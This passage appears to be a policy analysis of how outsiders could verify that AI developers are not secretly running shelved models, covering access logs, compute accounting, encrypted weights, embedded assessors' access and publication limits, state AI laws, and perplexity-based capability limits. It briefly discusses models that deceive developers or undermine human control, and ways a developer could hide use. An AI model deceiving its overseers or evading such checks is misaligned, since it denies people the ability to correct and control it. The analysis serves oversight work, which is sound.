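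Developers commonly use models before releasing them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, often long before release. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit evaluator METR says that it studied the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and that all four gave it access to their most capable internal models. Without other information, then, it is fairly likely that a developer's staff are using a model it has withheld.

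OpenAI came closer to a claim of non-use when its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes them as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". But a company can pause training and evaluation while its programmers keep using a model it has already trained.

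A checkable claim might read, "Since 1 October 2026, no employee, contractor or automated system at the company has run this model, or any model trained further from it, except in the safety tests on the attached list." The exception is hard to avoid, because researchers need to run a deceptive model to find out why it deceives. Because of the exception, finding the model running would not prove a violation.

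### The records and who holds them

Most of the evidence belongs to the developer:

| Record | Who holds it | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and access logs for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model | The developer, and a cloud provider if it stores the files | Who could load the model and who did | Copies made before logging began |
| Logs of internal requests | The developer | Which people and programs used the model, when, and often for what | A copy running outside the usual system or under another name |
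| Computing budgets | The developer, with totals at its cloud provider | Large-scale use | A few copies |
| Code histories and research notes | The developer | Work that staff credited to the model | Work that nobody credited |

Request logs would be the best place to start. If all internal use passes through one system, a verifier can search every request for the model's name, rather than only a sample. But staff may use a code name for the model, and one more day of training would change its hash. The verifier would therefore also need a record of which models the developer trained from which others. If GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, began as a copy of GPT-6.1, the public is using a descendant of the shelved model. A developer could also train a new model on the old one's answers and then delete the old one.

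A developer's computing accounts could reveal heavy use of a model but not light use. If a developer has 500,000 chips and its accounts balance to within 1%, as many as 5,000 chips could be unaccounted for. If one copy of the model needs 32 chips, about 150 copies could run on those. Five thousand copies would need 160,000 chips, almost a third of the total, and would be very hard to hide from anyone who saw the accounts. A cloud provider would see how many chips the developer rented, but probably not which model ran on them.

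Staff surveys are easy to run, but the answers can mislead. In February 2026, Anthropic cited a survey of internal model use in arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". That survey was about what a model could do, but counting a missing answer as a "no" would be a serious mistake in a check on non-use, because an engineer who is using a shelved model has a reason to skip the question. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

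A developer could make its promise not to use a shelved model easier to check by encrypting every copy and giving an outside assessor part of the key. Nobody could then load those copies without the assessor's knowledge. The method would not cover an unencrypted copy that someone had made earlier, so the developer would have to encrypt the model soon after deciding to shelve it, and the assessor would need access logs from before the encryption.

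### What the resident assessors can see and publish

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. The six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

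Altman had promised "employee level" access, but OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

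| Assessor and host | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks from Anthropic's models | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably test its monitoring later | Saved versions of the model, training records and monitoring records | Subject to OpenAI's general rules |
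| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models try to undermine human control | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | Subject to redaction, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training runs | Researchers placed inside the company | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

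None of these published tasks is to check that a model is not in use. The closest is in Amodei's original pledge, under which evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). If Anthropic promised not to use a certain model internally, METR's role could reasonably include checking that promise. At OpenAI, one of the four questions in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether models undermine human control during internal use. To answer it, Apollo's staff may look through records that would show a shelved model in use, but the question is about models that are in use.

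Even an assessor who came across such a model might be unable to tell the public. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it cannot publish results on internal-only models. That restriction would presumably apply to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI never released. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the directors could learn of a broken promise even if the public did not. OpenAI may refuse Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

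Apollo's agreement has a different restriction. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team still uses the shelved model. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo could not find the logs, Apollo could publish only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but verifiers often learn from employees' remarks which records to request.

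Anthropic's terms for METR have become less restrictive. Anthropic could veto the whole of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it did not redact anything. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) confirms that the resident team can publish without a veto. But for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence.

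Redaction should do less damage to a finding about non-use, because a competitor would learn very little from a statement such as "We searched all internal requests since 1 October and found none to this model." Getting permission to publish even that much can be difficult. In a 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm some important assumptions in a checklist but could not publish the answers. A developer could agree beforehand to make its answers about shelved models public.

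Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is hard to answer while METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent. However, METR publishes its disagreements with the companies it reviews. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

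Assessors could test a dated statement that nobody runs a named model more easily than most claims about whether a model is safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies do not make structured, standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

### What state law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. The statute defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, so a model that only employees use needs no report. Giving Mythos Preview to outside companies for their own security work would probably count as deployment, though giving a model to an outside group mainly to evaluate it would not.

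Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use in their published safety frameworks. They must send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. The law does not require them to list every model in use, so an official could read one and still not know whether GPT-6.1 Astra was running.

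The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. A developer would therefore not have to report a shelved model that misbehaved only in such tests, but might have to report one that deceived engineers during ordinary work.

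SB 53's main whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A programmer who notices colleagues using a shelved model may not have one of those jobs, and the use may not violate the act. As in Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military, the people who know what a system is for may have no safe way to tell anyone.

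A developer could largely close this gap by putting the promise in its safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks and prohibits materially false statements about compliance, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Secret use of the model would then break the law, and the safety staff could report it. But developers write their own frameworks, so one that wants to keep the option of using the model can leave the promise out.

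New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits could be more useful than faster incident reports for checking claims of non-use, because an auditor may examine records even when nothing has gone wrong. But an auditor checking compliance with a framework would have no reason to look for a shelved model unless the framework mentioned it.

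### Agreeing on a limit and how to measure it

In a 30 November 2026 essay, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards. Until then, it would in effect be claiming to have no model above that limit. According to The Rupture Brief, the essay does not name an outside verifier or a government overseer.

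The suggested yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing developers' models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The test applies after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and gives a probability for each next fragment, called a token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

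loss = average of −ln p, and perplexity = e^loss

A lower loss means better prediction. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private test code, and that models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to about 47%.

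Companies' loss figures are not yet comparable. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, published the company's loss curve in a reply on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Each company tests its models on its own code, and the more repetitive the code, the easier it is to predict. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies also split text into tokens differently. A passage with a total loss of 240 has an average loss of 1.00 per token if it is split into 240 tokens, and 0.80 if it is split into 300. The model has predicted the passage equally well in both cases, but the difference of 0.20 is almost as large as OpenAI's whole improvement from 0.99 to 0.76.

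Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would mostly correct for differences in how models split text into tokens, and using the same test text for every model would make the scores more comparable. The text would have to stay secret, because a model that had trained on it would predict it unusually well. Under a limit, companies would want their models to look weaker, and could choose unusually difficult test code or submit an earlier version of a model. To prevent this, an outside assessor would have to choose the text, run the test and confirm which model was running.

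Kaplan's larger objection is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Kaplan used. A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path".

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, capping perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would hold for those models, especially since companies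 under a cap would put more effort into other methods.

Perplexity could still be useful despite these problems. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, called it a natural metric for limits of this kind, and it could help an assessor notice a sudden advance within one company. A limit on capability would also need a measure taken after reinforcement learning, and someone to apply it to the company's unreleased models. Kaplan's reply suggests a role for evaluators inside the companies. They would need a complete list of models as well as the test, since a company could submit a weaker model and keep a stronger one for its staff. Monitoring training in data centres might help expose the omission.

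The United States and Russia disagreed about the range of the 9M729 missile, but they both measured range in kilometres and accepted the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold. AI companies do not yet have a common scale for measuring capability. If one company reports a loss of 0.75 on its own code and another reports 0.80 on different code, an assessor cannot tell which model is more capable or whether either has crossed a shared limit.
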